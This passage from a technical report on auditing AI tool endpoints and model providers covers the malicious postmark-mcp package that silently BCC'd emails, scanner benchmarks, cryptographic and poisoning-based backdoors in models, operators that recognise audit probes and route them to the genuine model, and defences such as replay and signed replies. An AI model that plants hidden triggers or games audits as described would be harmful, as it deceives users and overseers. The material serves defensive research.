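A user's software can also store the address of a remote endpoint and a hash of a local package. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 endpoints with more than one published version had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The operator of a remote endpoint can also replace its code without changing the address or descriptions, and the user can't detect this with a hash because they don't have the package.

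### Forged results

If an endpoint returns a false account balance, the client's log records that balance, so detecting the forgery requires a correct answer from another source. A tester can add a record directly to a database and read it back through the tool, or write a record through the tool and check it in the database. For an exchange-rate tool, the tester can request the rate for a past date and compare it with the rate a central bank published.

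These active tests are simpler than most probes of a model because one wrong digit is enough to show an error, so the tester needs no statistics. Some errors will have causes other than tampering, such as an out-of-date copy of a record. An endpoint that falsifies only one customer's records will pass every test that uses other customers' records.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company published postmark-mcp on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. The package let agents send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's own GitHub project. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer's address.

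Suppose an agent used this version to email a customer a password reset link. The client's log would show the tool's name, the customer's address, the text of the email and a result reporting success. It would not show the BCC address, because the package added it after receiving the call. The report of success would be true, since the customer would receive the email.

Several plausible tests would have missed the theft:

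- A tester who sent an email to their own inbox would have found it intact, because recipients can't see BCC addresses.
- A hash of the tool definitions would probably have matched, since Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16.
- A list of the hosts that the package contacted might have looked normal, because the copy went out as part of an ordinary request to Postmark.

A program that compared the recipients in Postmark's log with those in the client's log could have found the extra address after the first email, without sending a probe. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the developer's domain, and The Stack reports that Postmark also told users to check their logs.

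Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 for a suspicious change in behaviour, and its researchers then found the added line in the code. Koi, which sells the software, does not say whether the software ran the package or compared its code with the previous version. Either method could have worked. A comparison would have shown a single new line containing an unfamiliar email address.

The package seems to have turned malicious within days, although Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to September 17. If both dates are right, all fifteen clean versions appeared within about two days. Koi published its findings on September 25, according to Semgrep's *So the first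 malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). A company that waited two weeks before installing any new package or version would have avoided this one, but only because someone else had examined it in the meantime.

The number of stolen emails is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and that each user's organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it.

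### Running endpoints and watching what they do

A tester can run a local endpoint in a sandbox and record its side effects. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that logs the requests an endpoint sends to outside services. For postmark-mcp, the tester would have needed to check the logged requests for a recipient that the agent had not named.

The tester can also plant data and see where it turns up. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) puts unique marker strings in files, tool arguments and environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from its machine and which often include keys. It then calls the tools and searches the results for the markers. The researchers managed to run 35 of 100 popular repositories. In a second, more thorough pass, 33 ran again, and markers appeared in the results of 12.

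A marker in a result does not prove theft. One endpoint returned the planted value of an environment variable, and another only repeated a made-up repository name in an error message. Returning the variable's value is more serious because the result goes to the model through any router on the way, so a real key would reach parties that had no need for it.

Four of the 33 repositories tried to contact the network although their tools' descriptions gave no sign that they would. One was a desktop configuration tool that tried to reach a host for browser support. The mismatch could come from incomplete descriptions or from errors in the software that classified them, but it is a good reason to read the code.

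The method is better at finding leaks in results than at finding hidden traffic. In a trial on 30 purpose-built programs, it raised no false alarms and detected 16 of the 18 it should have flagged. It missed the other two, which contacted an attacker's server, because their output did not reveal the contact. It would also miss planted data that an endpoint had encrypted or compressed.

Many endpoints can't be tested like this because they don't run. Afsar drew 400 local endpoints at random from npm packages in the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange, 37.5% failed to start properly, and 13.3% needed credentials. Live remote endpoints can also disappear between tests. Of 464 that Padilla reached on July 21, 2026, 193 were gone three days later.

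None of these three studies compared tool results with known correct answers, so they give no estimate of how often endpoints forge results. Padilla mainly looked for flaws that an outsider could exploit, and Afsar examined only the tool lists.

### How well scanners detect malicious tools

Most scanners read a tool's code or description without running it. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, tested six of them. They had language models write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as sending files to an attacker, deleting records or wasting processor time. They also inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools. To measure false positives, they used 1,147 repositories of real tools that they presumed harmless. Averaged over the 13 behaviours, the scanners flagged:

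| Scanner | Purpose-built malicious tools | Real tools with malicious code added | Harmless repositories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in any kind of code. The other three scanners use language models to examine agent tools specifically. Two of them, AntGroup's and Tencent's, were hardly informative because each flagged altered tools and harmless repositories at almost the same rate.

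Running all six would give reviewers a lot of work. If 10 of 1,000 tools were malicious, and the false-positive rate for repositories also held for single tools, a reviewer would have to examine about 660 flagged tools to find nine malicious ones. Hu and colleagues checked 200 flagged tools from the harmless set by hand and found nothing explicitly malicious.

Cisco's scanner is the most useful of the six for some attacks, because it almost never flagged a harmless repository. It caught 86% of the real tools that Hu and colleagues had altered to send a user's data to a remote address, but none of those altered to insert false records into a database. The 86% rate may not apply to a case like postmark-mcp, where the data left through the service that the tool was supposed to use.

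Scanners also performed poorly in other tests. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, generated 120 malicious endpoints covering 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with malicious instructions in their descriptions. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled more than 37,000 runnable endpoints. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the endpoints they examined as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts that the researchers checked by hand were correct.

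Running a tool works better when the tester knows what to look for. Hu and colleagues ran each generated tool in a test environment with fake files, databases and credentials, and kept it only if it did the intended harm. All 1,300 tools that remained were therefore exposed by execution, but this doesn't measure how well a sandbox would detect an unknown attack. The researchers knew which file or address to watch, and they designed the altered tools to run the malicious code on every call, while a real attacker could add a trigger so that it runs only on some calls.

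*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable endpoints. Running the endpoints in a sandbox exposed all nine, while a program that read their code missed the seven written in JavaScript. This suggests that the program couldn't handle JavaScript, rather than that reading code is ineffective in general.

### The cost of a test call

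A test call to a tool may email a customer, book a flight or delete a file, while a probe of a model uses a few tokens and normally changes nothing outside the conversation. Repeating a tool call multiplies the damage, and rare tampering takes many calls to detect. By the formula for missed triggers, a tester needs 299 calls for a 95% chance of seeing tampering that affects 1% of them. For a payment tool with a fee of 30 cents per transfer, that would mean 299 real transfers and about $90 in fees.

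Researchers therefore avoid the tools that could do the most harm. Afsar called no tools with side effects. The software that Tan and colleagues used skipped tools whose names or descriptions mentioned actions such as deleting, writing or installing, and prioritized those that read or list things. It would probably not have called the email tool in postmark-mcp, so the malicious line would not have run.

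MCP lets an endpoint label each tool as read-only or destructive, which could help a tester decide what is safe to call, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had no labels of this kind. The endpoint also writes the labels itself, so a malicious endpoint can label a destructive tool as read-only.

For a local endpoint, the tester can replace the outside services with imitations. A fake email service can accept every message, record all the recipients, and deliver nothing. These imitations take work to build, and an endpoint may fail if they are not realistic enough. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 endpoints with 12,230 tools. Automated analysis took only 75 seconds per tool, but people also had to inspect the arguments and results of tools with complex behaviour.

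A tester normally can't stop a remote endpoint from contacting real services, but can give it a separate account with an empty mailbox, a small spending limit or a database of invented customers. This limits the damage, but an operator who notices that the account contains nothing of value can choose not to misuse it.

When a tool can't safely be called as a test, a company has to check the real calls instead. It can compare its agent's log with the records of the bank, email service or database that carried out each action, and investigate any payment, recipient or change that the agent did not request. This passive check reveals only what passes through a service whose records the company can read. If postmark-mcp had sent the copies straight to the developer's server, Postmark's log would have looked normal.

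## Tampering designed to pass the test

An attacker who expects a test can try to avoid tampering with the tester's requests. How well this works depends on what the attacker wants. An operator who uses a cheaper model to save money has to use it on requests that customers send, so a tester can test for this by sending similar requests. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that changes the output when the input contains a trigger. It is harder to test for because the attacker can choose a trigger that nobody else would send.

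### A backdoor that no series of queries can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is as accurate as one without a backdoor, but it approves any application in which the company has slightly changed a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The company could charge applicants for making these changes.

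The construction relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, which doesn't help them forge signatures. The backdoored model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives exactly the original model's output, so a tester who can't forge a signature never sees a difference.

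Guessing will almost certainly fail. In a simplified version of the construction, which uses a secret pattern of $n$ bits in place of a signature, a guessed input matches the pattern with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n=128$, a tester who sent a billion queries a second for a century would find a match with probability about $10^{-20}$.

The theorem for the signature version has these conditions:

- Secure digital signatures exist. This follows if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.
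- The tester can only send queries and read the outputs. Each query may depend on earlier answers.
- The tester's computing time is limited. It may grow as any fixed power of the security parameter $n$, which sets the length of the keys, but not exponentially.
- The model returns a label or a number, and its input is long enough to hold a signature.

The theorem covers every way of training such a model. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A$ any test that meets these conditions. Then

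$$\left|\Pr[A \text{ flags } \tilde h] - \Pr[A \text{ flags } h]\right|$$

shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$. The detection rate is therefore practically equal to the false-positive rate, and flipping a coin would work as well.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem proves only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Ordinary backdoors have much less precise triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. A tester with only query access might therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

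The theorem does not limit tests that compare the weights with a trusted copy. If an intruder replaces a model's weights with a backdoored version, the new file has a different hash from the original, even if the two models agree on every query. But only the operator can make this comparison, because a customer can't see the file. It also misses a backdoor that the model's developer planted before anyone made the trusted copy.

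Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the weights but no trusted copy may still notice the signature check inside the model. They also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who can read all the weights, but only for simple networks whose first layer is random. They call this a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks that are trained further in the usual way.

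An owner might also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, since it is possible to build networks that further training leaves unchanged, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. As a defense, they propose averaging the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's changes to the input, and an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make bigger changes.

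### Recovering triggers from the weights

Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples of the trigger and the desired response to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method can't produce a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct. The model has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

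Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one secret rule, the backdoor was triggered if the number in a certain position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples, but on new lists both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The backdoor therefore didn't work, and the defender couldn't recover the rule.

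The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. In a further experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO, an existing search method, to find likely triggers from the weights. When the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, the results were as good as with true examples. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed.

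Other methods look for the trigger directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the weights of two small models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token the method ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The method failed on eight models trained to resist it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

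Another scanner generates text from the suspect model without a prompt, because the model may repeat a memorised trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Kaneko's proof does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, which an intruder on an inference server may be able to do. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The operator's best defence against such an intruder is the comparison with a trusted copy.

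### Operators who recognise the test

An operator can hide model substitution without cryptography by recognising the tester's requests and sending them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would defeat any test based on known, fixed questions, but they did not measure it. In their experiments on partial substitution, 20% of the replies came from a copy of the model with weights rounded to 8 bits, and Model Equality Testing flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

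Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of evasion against *CertClaim*, their audit for checking which model is behind a coding agent. The tester gives the agent coding tasks and records how it works, including how many calls it makes and how it moves between reading, editing and testing code. The tester also sends probes outside the coding sessions, and for some of these compares the wording of the replies with the genuine model's.

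Before the audit, the tester lists the settings an honest provider may use, such as different temperatures, reasoning modes and system prompts, and collects a reference for each. CertClaim flags the service only if no single setting on the list explains all the evidence. A service therefore can't pass if its coding matches the genuine model only under one setting and its replies to probes match only under another.

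Lu and colleagues tested eight advertised models in 18 combinations of model, agent program and task set. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 7.1%, against a target of 5%. CertClaim detected every full substitution in 16 of the combinations. In the other two, which involved the open-weight coding model Devstral, it detected 80%. It missed most blends of Devstral with a small share of its predecessor's weights.

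In the same trials, AgentProv flagged 51% to 83% of honest services. KBF flagged no honest services for most models, but it flagged every honest GPT-5.6 Sol service. Both tests had done much better in their own developers' trials, which is a reason to test CertClaim independently too.

### How well CertClaim detects partial substitution

One batch of CertClaim tasks consists of six coding sessions. When the operator sent only part of the traffic to a substitute, the average detection rates were:

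| Advertised model | A quarter switched, 1 batch | A quarter switched, 4 batches | Half switched, 1 batch | Half switched, 4 batches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77% | 87% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Devstral | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Five closed models | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

For the closed models, the operator switched individual calls instead of whole sessions, and the "quarter" was 30%. CertClaim did worst on GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting only 50% of such services, and running four batches did not help. The rate for each combination is a multiple of one-twelfth, so each may come from only about a dozen audits.

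When the operator decides separately for each call, there is a limit that no test can exceed. If the substitute answers a share $\varepsilon$ of the calls, the audit contains $N$ calls and the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, then the detection rate is at most

$$\alpha + 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

This is the formula for missed triggers with the permitted false-flag rate, $\alpha$, added. For an audit of 100 calls with $\alpha$ at 5%, the limit is almost 100% if the operator switches 30% of calls, 68% if it switches 1%, and about 15% if it switches 0.1%. The limit for GPT-5.6 Sol is far above 50%, so the poor result there is probably due to CertClaim's lack of sensitivity.

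An operator can also run the substitute under whichever permitted setting makes it look most like the advertised model. CertClaim still detected 97.5% of these services for Qwen3.5-27B, all of them for Qwen3-Coder and 90% for Devstral. Permitting more settings protects more of the honest providers, but Lu and colleagues prove that it can only lower the best detection rate a test can achieve.

### When the operator recognises part of the audit

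CertClaim's separate probes look different from a coding agent's requests, so an operator might recognise them. To simulate this for Qwen3.5-27B, Lu and colleagues replaced some of the substitute's replies to these probes with replies from the genuine model. The detection rate then depended on the substitute:

| Substitute | No probes recognised | Half recognised | 90% recognised | All recognised |
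|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy with weights rounded to 4 bits | 100% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Edited version that behaves much like the original | 100% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Version altered to stop refusing requests | 100% | 100% | 32% | 25% |
| Seven other substitutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Six of the seven other substitutes coded so differently from the genuine model that the tasks alone revealed them in every audit, but the tasks revealed the seventh, Qwen3.6-27B, in only 52%. CertClaim still caught Qwen3.6-27B when the operator recognised every probe, probably because the genuine replies matched only the default setting and Qwen3.6-27B's coding did not fit that setting. The 4-bit copy and the edited version coded almost exactly like the genuine model, so CertClaim needed the probes to catch them. The version that no longer refuses requests is the most worrying of the three for safety,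 and CertClaim missed most of the services using it once the operator recognised 90% of the probes.

The operator might also recognise the coding tasks. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits, with tasks they had written themselves or adapted from programming exercises. The classifier then recognised at least 99.6% of such audits while wrongly flagging 1% of real requests. Lu and colleagues did not rerun CertClaim against an operator who sends the recognised sessions to the genuine model, but such an operator would presumably pass almost every time.

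### Why tasks from users' own projects are harder to recognise

Lu and colleagues also built audits from 506 real issues (bug reports or change requests) from 11 software projects, using the text of each issue exactly as filed. The classifier had to distinguish these from 1,599 other issues in the same projects. It flagged at most 1.1% of the audits and 1% of the other issues, which is hardly better than chance. Even after 300 leaked audits, its AUC was only 0.54.

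A classifier can tell test requests from ordinary ones only if they differ. If both come from the same source, any rule based on their content flags the same share of each. An operator who wanted to send 90% of the tests to the genuine model would have to send about 90% of customers' requests there too, and would lose most of the savings.

Audit requests need to come from the same projects as the ordinary requests. When the ordinary requests came from other projects, the classifier's AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.98, because it could recognise the vocabulary of the audited projects. A company auditing its coding service should therefore use new issues from its own code. The issues in the trial came from SWE-bench, a public collection, so an operator with a copy could recognise them by looking them up. The trial didn't measure this risk, because the classifier only looked for patterns in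 the wording.

CertClaim still separated the substitutes from the honest services perfectly when the tasks used real issues, though with the help of the separate probes. An operator who recognised those probes could pass off a 4-bit copy. LINEUP avoids this weakness because it sends the router only ordinary conversation.

### Secret and renewed probes, timing and accounts

Keeping probes secret helps only until an example leaks. Tian's classifier recognised 98% of probes once it had examples of each kind, but few probes of kinds missing from its examples. CertClaim's results show that a renewed probe has to differ in style as well as content. Its written tasks had new numbers and test cases every time, but the classifier still recognised them, even when they came from templates missing from the leaked audits.

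Secrecy also prevents a provider accused on the basis of a test from checking whether the test was fair. The tester could publish the probes after retiring them.

Testing at random times is a sensible precaution, but it is supported only by argument, and Lu and colleagues did not test it. Suppose an operator uses a cheaper model for two hours a day. A test at nine every morning might never fall within those hours. A daily test at a random time has a one-in-twelve chance of doing so each day, so after 35 days the chance of at least one hit is about 95%. Random timing wouldn't help if the operator could recognise the probes by their content.

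A tester who keeps repeating an audit will eventually flag an honest service by chance unless the statistics allow for it. Lu and colleagues prove that their audit can handle this. Let $p_r$ be the p-value of audit $r$, the probability that an honest service would look at least this suspicious. The tester multiplies the results together:

$$E_t = \prod_{r=1}^{t} \kappa\, p_r^{\kappa-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes beforehand. The tester flags the service as soon as $E_t$ reaches 20, and the chance of ever flagging an honest service is then at most 5%. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, an audit with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so two such audits in a row are enough. An audit with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Every audit needs new tasks and new reference data, which makes a long series expensive.

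Testing from several accounts is also untried. It should help against an operator who exempts one known tester's account, but new accounts would all miss tampering by a router like the one that waited for 50 requests before injecting code. Testing from developers' ordinary work accounts avoids both problems.

None of these precautions helps against a signature-based backdoor, because no ordinary request contains a valid signature, whatever its timing or account. If the operator logged the input when the attacker used the backdoor, anyone could resend it to the same model and get the same altered output, which would be strong evidence of tampering. The operator could then block that input. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even many such inputs don't help anyone produce a new one, so a tester could not use them to check whether another model has the same kind of backdoor with a different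 key.

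## Replaying requests, signing replies and attesting hardware

An operator that behaves well only when it recognises a probe can still be caught if somebody checks ordinary requests afterwards. A checker with the model's weights can replay logged requests, a provider can sign its replies, and special hardware can attest which program is running. Most of these safeguards need help from the provider or the router, and none covers every kind of tampering.

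### How Token-DiFR replays a reply

Replies to the same request can differ even without tampering, so a checker can't simply regenerate a logged reply and compare the two texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes Token-DiFR, a method that holds the deliberate randomness constant and measures the remaining differences.

Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the provider and the checker share a seed, they should therefore pick the same token unless a rounding difference tips a close contest. The procedure is:

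1. The provider answers a request using the agreed seed, and the user or the provider logs the request, the settings, the seed and the reply.
2. The checker feeds the request and the whole logged reply into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, which is faster than writing the reply again.
3. At each position, the checker adds the seed's random numbers to the scores and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked.
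4. The checker measures how far the logged token fell short of that pick, averages this gap over many tokens, and compares the average with the averages of honest servers.

With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$, $g_i$ for its random number, $T$ for the temperature and $t$ for the logged token, the gap is

$$d = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose "York" has a total of 2.3 and "City" a total of 2.1. If the log contains "York", the gap is 0. If it contains "City", the gap is 0.2, which rounding might explain. A logged token with a total of −3 would leave a gap of 5.3, which rounding almost never produces. Token-DiFR caps very large gaps so that a few odd tokens don't dominate the average. Just counting mismatches is also possible but works less well, because it treats gaps of 0.2 and 5.3 alike.

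The trusted copy always continues from the logged text, so one different token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. In the trials, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest.

### How much output a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts, with honest runs on different GPUs and deliberate deviations. The hardest of the three was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, depended on how many tokens the checker replayed:

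| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A few paragraphs of output are enough to detect heavily rounded weights, while subtler rounding takes thousands of tokens. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, whose outputs differed by about as much as the temperature change caused. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

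A checker without the seed can instead measure how probable each logged token is under the trusted copy. For some deviations, this needs 5 to 10 times as much output as a check with the seed, and an operator can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights until its average on this measure matched the genuine model's. The measure then did little better than chance at detecting the 4-bit weights, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected them.

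A related method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send a compressed summary of the model's activations with each reply. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and send the correct summary, so the method doesn't show that the model wrote the reply.

### Choosing requests after the operator has answered them

With replay, the checker can wait until the replies exist before choosing which requests to examine, so the operator cannot recognise a test and treat it differently.

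Suppose an operator sends 5% of requests to a copy of the model with 4-bit weights. By the formula for missed triggers, a random sample of 59 logged replies has a 95% chance of including at least one from that copy, and a long reply contains enough tokens to be judged on its own. The threshold for flagging a reply has to be strict, because with a 1% false-positive rate per reply, 59 honest replies would produce at least one false flag 45% of the time. A rate of 0.1% would lower that to about 6%.

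This advantage depends on having seeds for ordinary requests. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so anyone with the weights can replay a reply without the provider's help. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could then serve the genuine model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise. To make replies at other temperatures replayable too, providers would have to let users choose a seed for each request and disclose how their servers use it.

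The researchers tested the temperature-zero version on five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit rounding it advertised. The other three differed more. Of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Undisclosed but harmless settings therefore complicate replay, as they do the tests for model substitution.

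### What a replay misses

Replaying a request requires the model's weights. Outsiders can replay requests to open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but only the provider, or someone it trusts with the weights, can replay requests to closed models such as GPT and Claude.

The log also has to match what users received. If an intruder alters replies on their way out but leaves the genuine ones in the server's log, every replay will pass. Users who keep their own copy of each request and reply can detect the alteration by replaying that copy or comparing its hash with the server's entry.

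Even with a truthful log, replay is poorly suited to catching a single altered command, because one wrong package name hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens. Isolated odd tokens are not conclusive evidence either. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the checker's settings would have excluded about 0.04% of logged tokens, or about two in a coding session of 5,000 tokens. A checker could examine how improbable each odd token was, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test edits to a single command.

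Mathematical proofs that a server ran the right computation would avoid the need to trust anyone's statistics, but they are currently far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Deterministic serving and exact comparison

If a server always produced exactly the same numbers for the same request, a checker could compare replies exactly, and one differing token would show that something had changed. Two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer a mode meant to do this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's. In 50 trials with the same prompt, ordinary serving gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave one. SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it works above temperature zero. vLLM's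 *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode, still in beta, which the operator switches on for the whole server.

These modes don't yet guarantee what a replay needs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether a model's scores stay identical, down to the last bit, when the server handles the same text in different ways. One of their comparisons bears directly on replay. A server writes a reply one token at a time, while a checker feeds in the finished reply all at once, and the software may use different routines for the two. Out of 384 comparisons, the numbers of exact matches were:

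| Serving software and attention routines | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

A difference in the last bit seldom changes which token the server picks, so most replayed tokens would still match. But a mismatch would no longer prove tampering. The checker could avoid the problem by generating the reply one token at a time, though this would take more computing time.

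Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, runs on a single GPU and has a machine-checked proof that batching and stored intermediate results don't affect the scores. The proof depends on some assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different type of GPU or a different compiler version, so a checker would need to match both.

Estimates of the cost vary widely:

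- SGLang's deterministic mode was 34% slower on average with its two faster sets of routines, compared with about 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging.
- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that routines unaffected by batch size reduced a server's throughput by up to 74%. Their alternative pads every batch to the same size and keeps the faster ordinary routines, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the slower ones.
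- *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed determinism to ten that didn't cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only 1.8% more latency for its developers' own system, which runs on fixed hardware and software.

These figures come from different models, GPUs and baselines, so they don't show which system has the least overhead. But they suggest that most providers would notice the overhead. A provider might therefore be tempted to use the deterministic mode only for customers who ask for it, which would again let a dishonest operator identify the requests that somebody might check.

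### Signing replies

Replaying a request requires the model's weights, but a user can check a signed reply with only the provider's public key. The provider signs each reply with a secret key, and the user's software verifies the signature before acting on the reply. A router doesn't have the secret key, so it can't change the signed parts without making the signature invalid.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a version that covers both the request and the reply. Suppose a developer asks for Claude Opus through a router. The developer's software adds a random number to the request and marks a signature as required. The provider hashes the request together with the random number, hashes the complete reply, and signs both hashes. The developer's software then recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received.

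If the router replaces the package name in an install command, the reply's hash no longer matches. If it changes the model name from Opus to Haiku or adds hidden instructions, the provider signs a different request from the one the developer sent. The random number stops the router from returning an old signed reply to the same question. If the router removes the signature, the software rejects the reply.

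Many replies arrive in pieces, so AEX links them. With $h_i$ for the hash of piece $i$, the provider computes

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, h_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $c_0$ depends on the request. The provider signs the last value. Dropping, changing or reordering a piece changes every later value, so the final signature fails. An agent should therefore wait for that signature before it runs a command.

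To allow for legitimate changes, such as format conversion, AEX lets a trusted router sign a receipt for each one, and the user decides which routers to trust. Luo and colleagues' narrower approach, sign-c, signs only the parts that determine what an agent does: the tool calls with their arguments, the reason the reply ended, a hash of the request, and the session and turn numbers. Before signing, the software puts these parts into a standard form so that a router can reorder fields or change the spacing without invalidating the signature. The text and the model name in the reply stay unsigned, so a router could still alter an instruction that the developer reads and follows by hand.

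### How well signatures expose edited tool calls

Luo and colleagues first showed why inspecting commands is not enough. Their router changed one piece of code in each reply so that it still worked but contained a security weakness. On a set of programming problems, the altered solutions passed the public tests 62% of the time, compared with 65% for unaltered ones. Of the altered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the weakness. The best content detector they tried caught 30% of the altered replies at a 5% false-positive rate. The client-side log and policy gate from the larger router study are similarly limited because they lack the original command.

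Sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding replies that the researchers replayed. It accepted all 694 honest replies in another test, which puts its false-positive rate below about 0.4% by the $3/n$ approximation. The trials covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not replies that a router had reassembled from pieces or translated between providers' formats. Signing, verification and an optional layer of encryption added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to requests that took about 18 seconds.

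Guan tested AEX on a single machine with a simulated provider. Across five scenarios, verifying a reply took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The calculation is therefore fast, but the test doesn't show how AEX would perform in a large commercial service.

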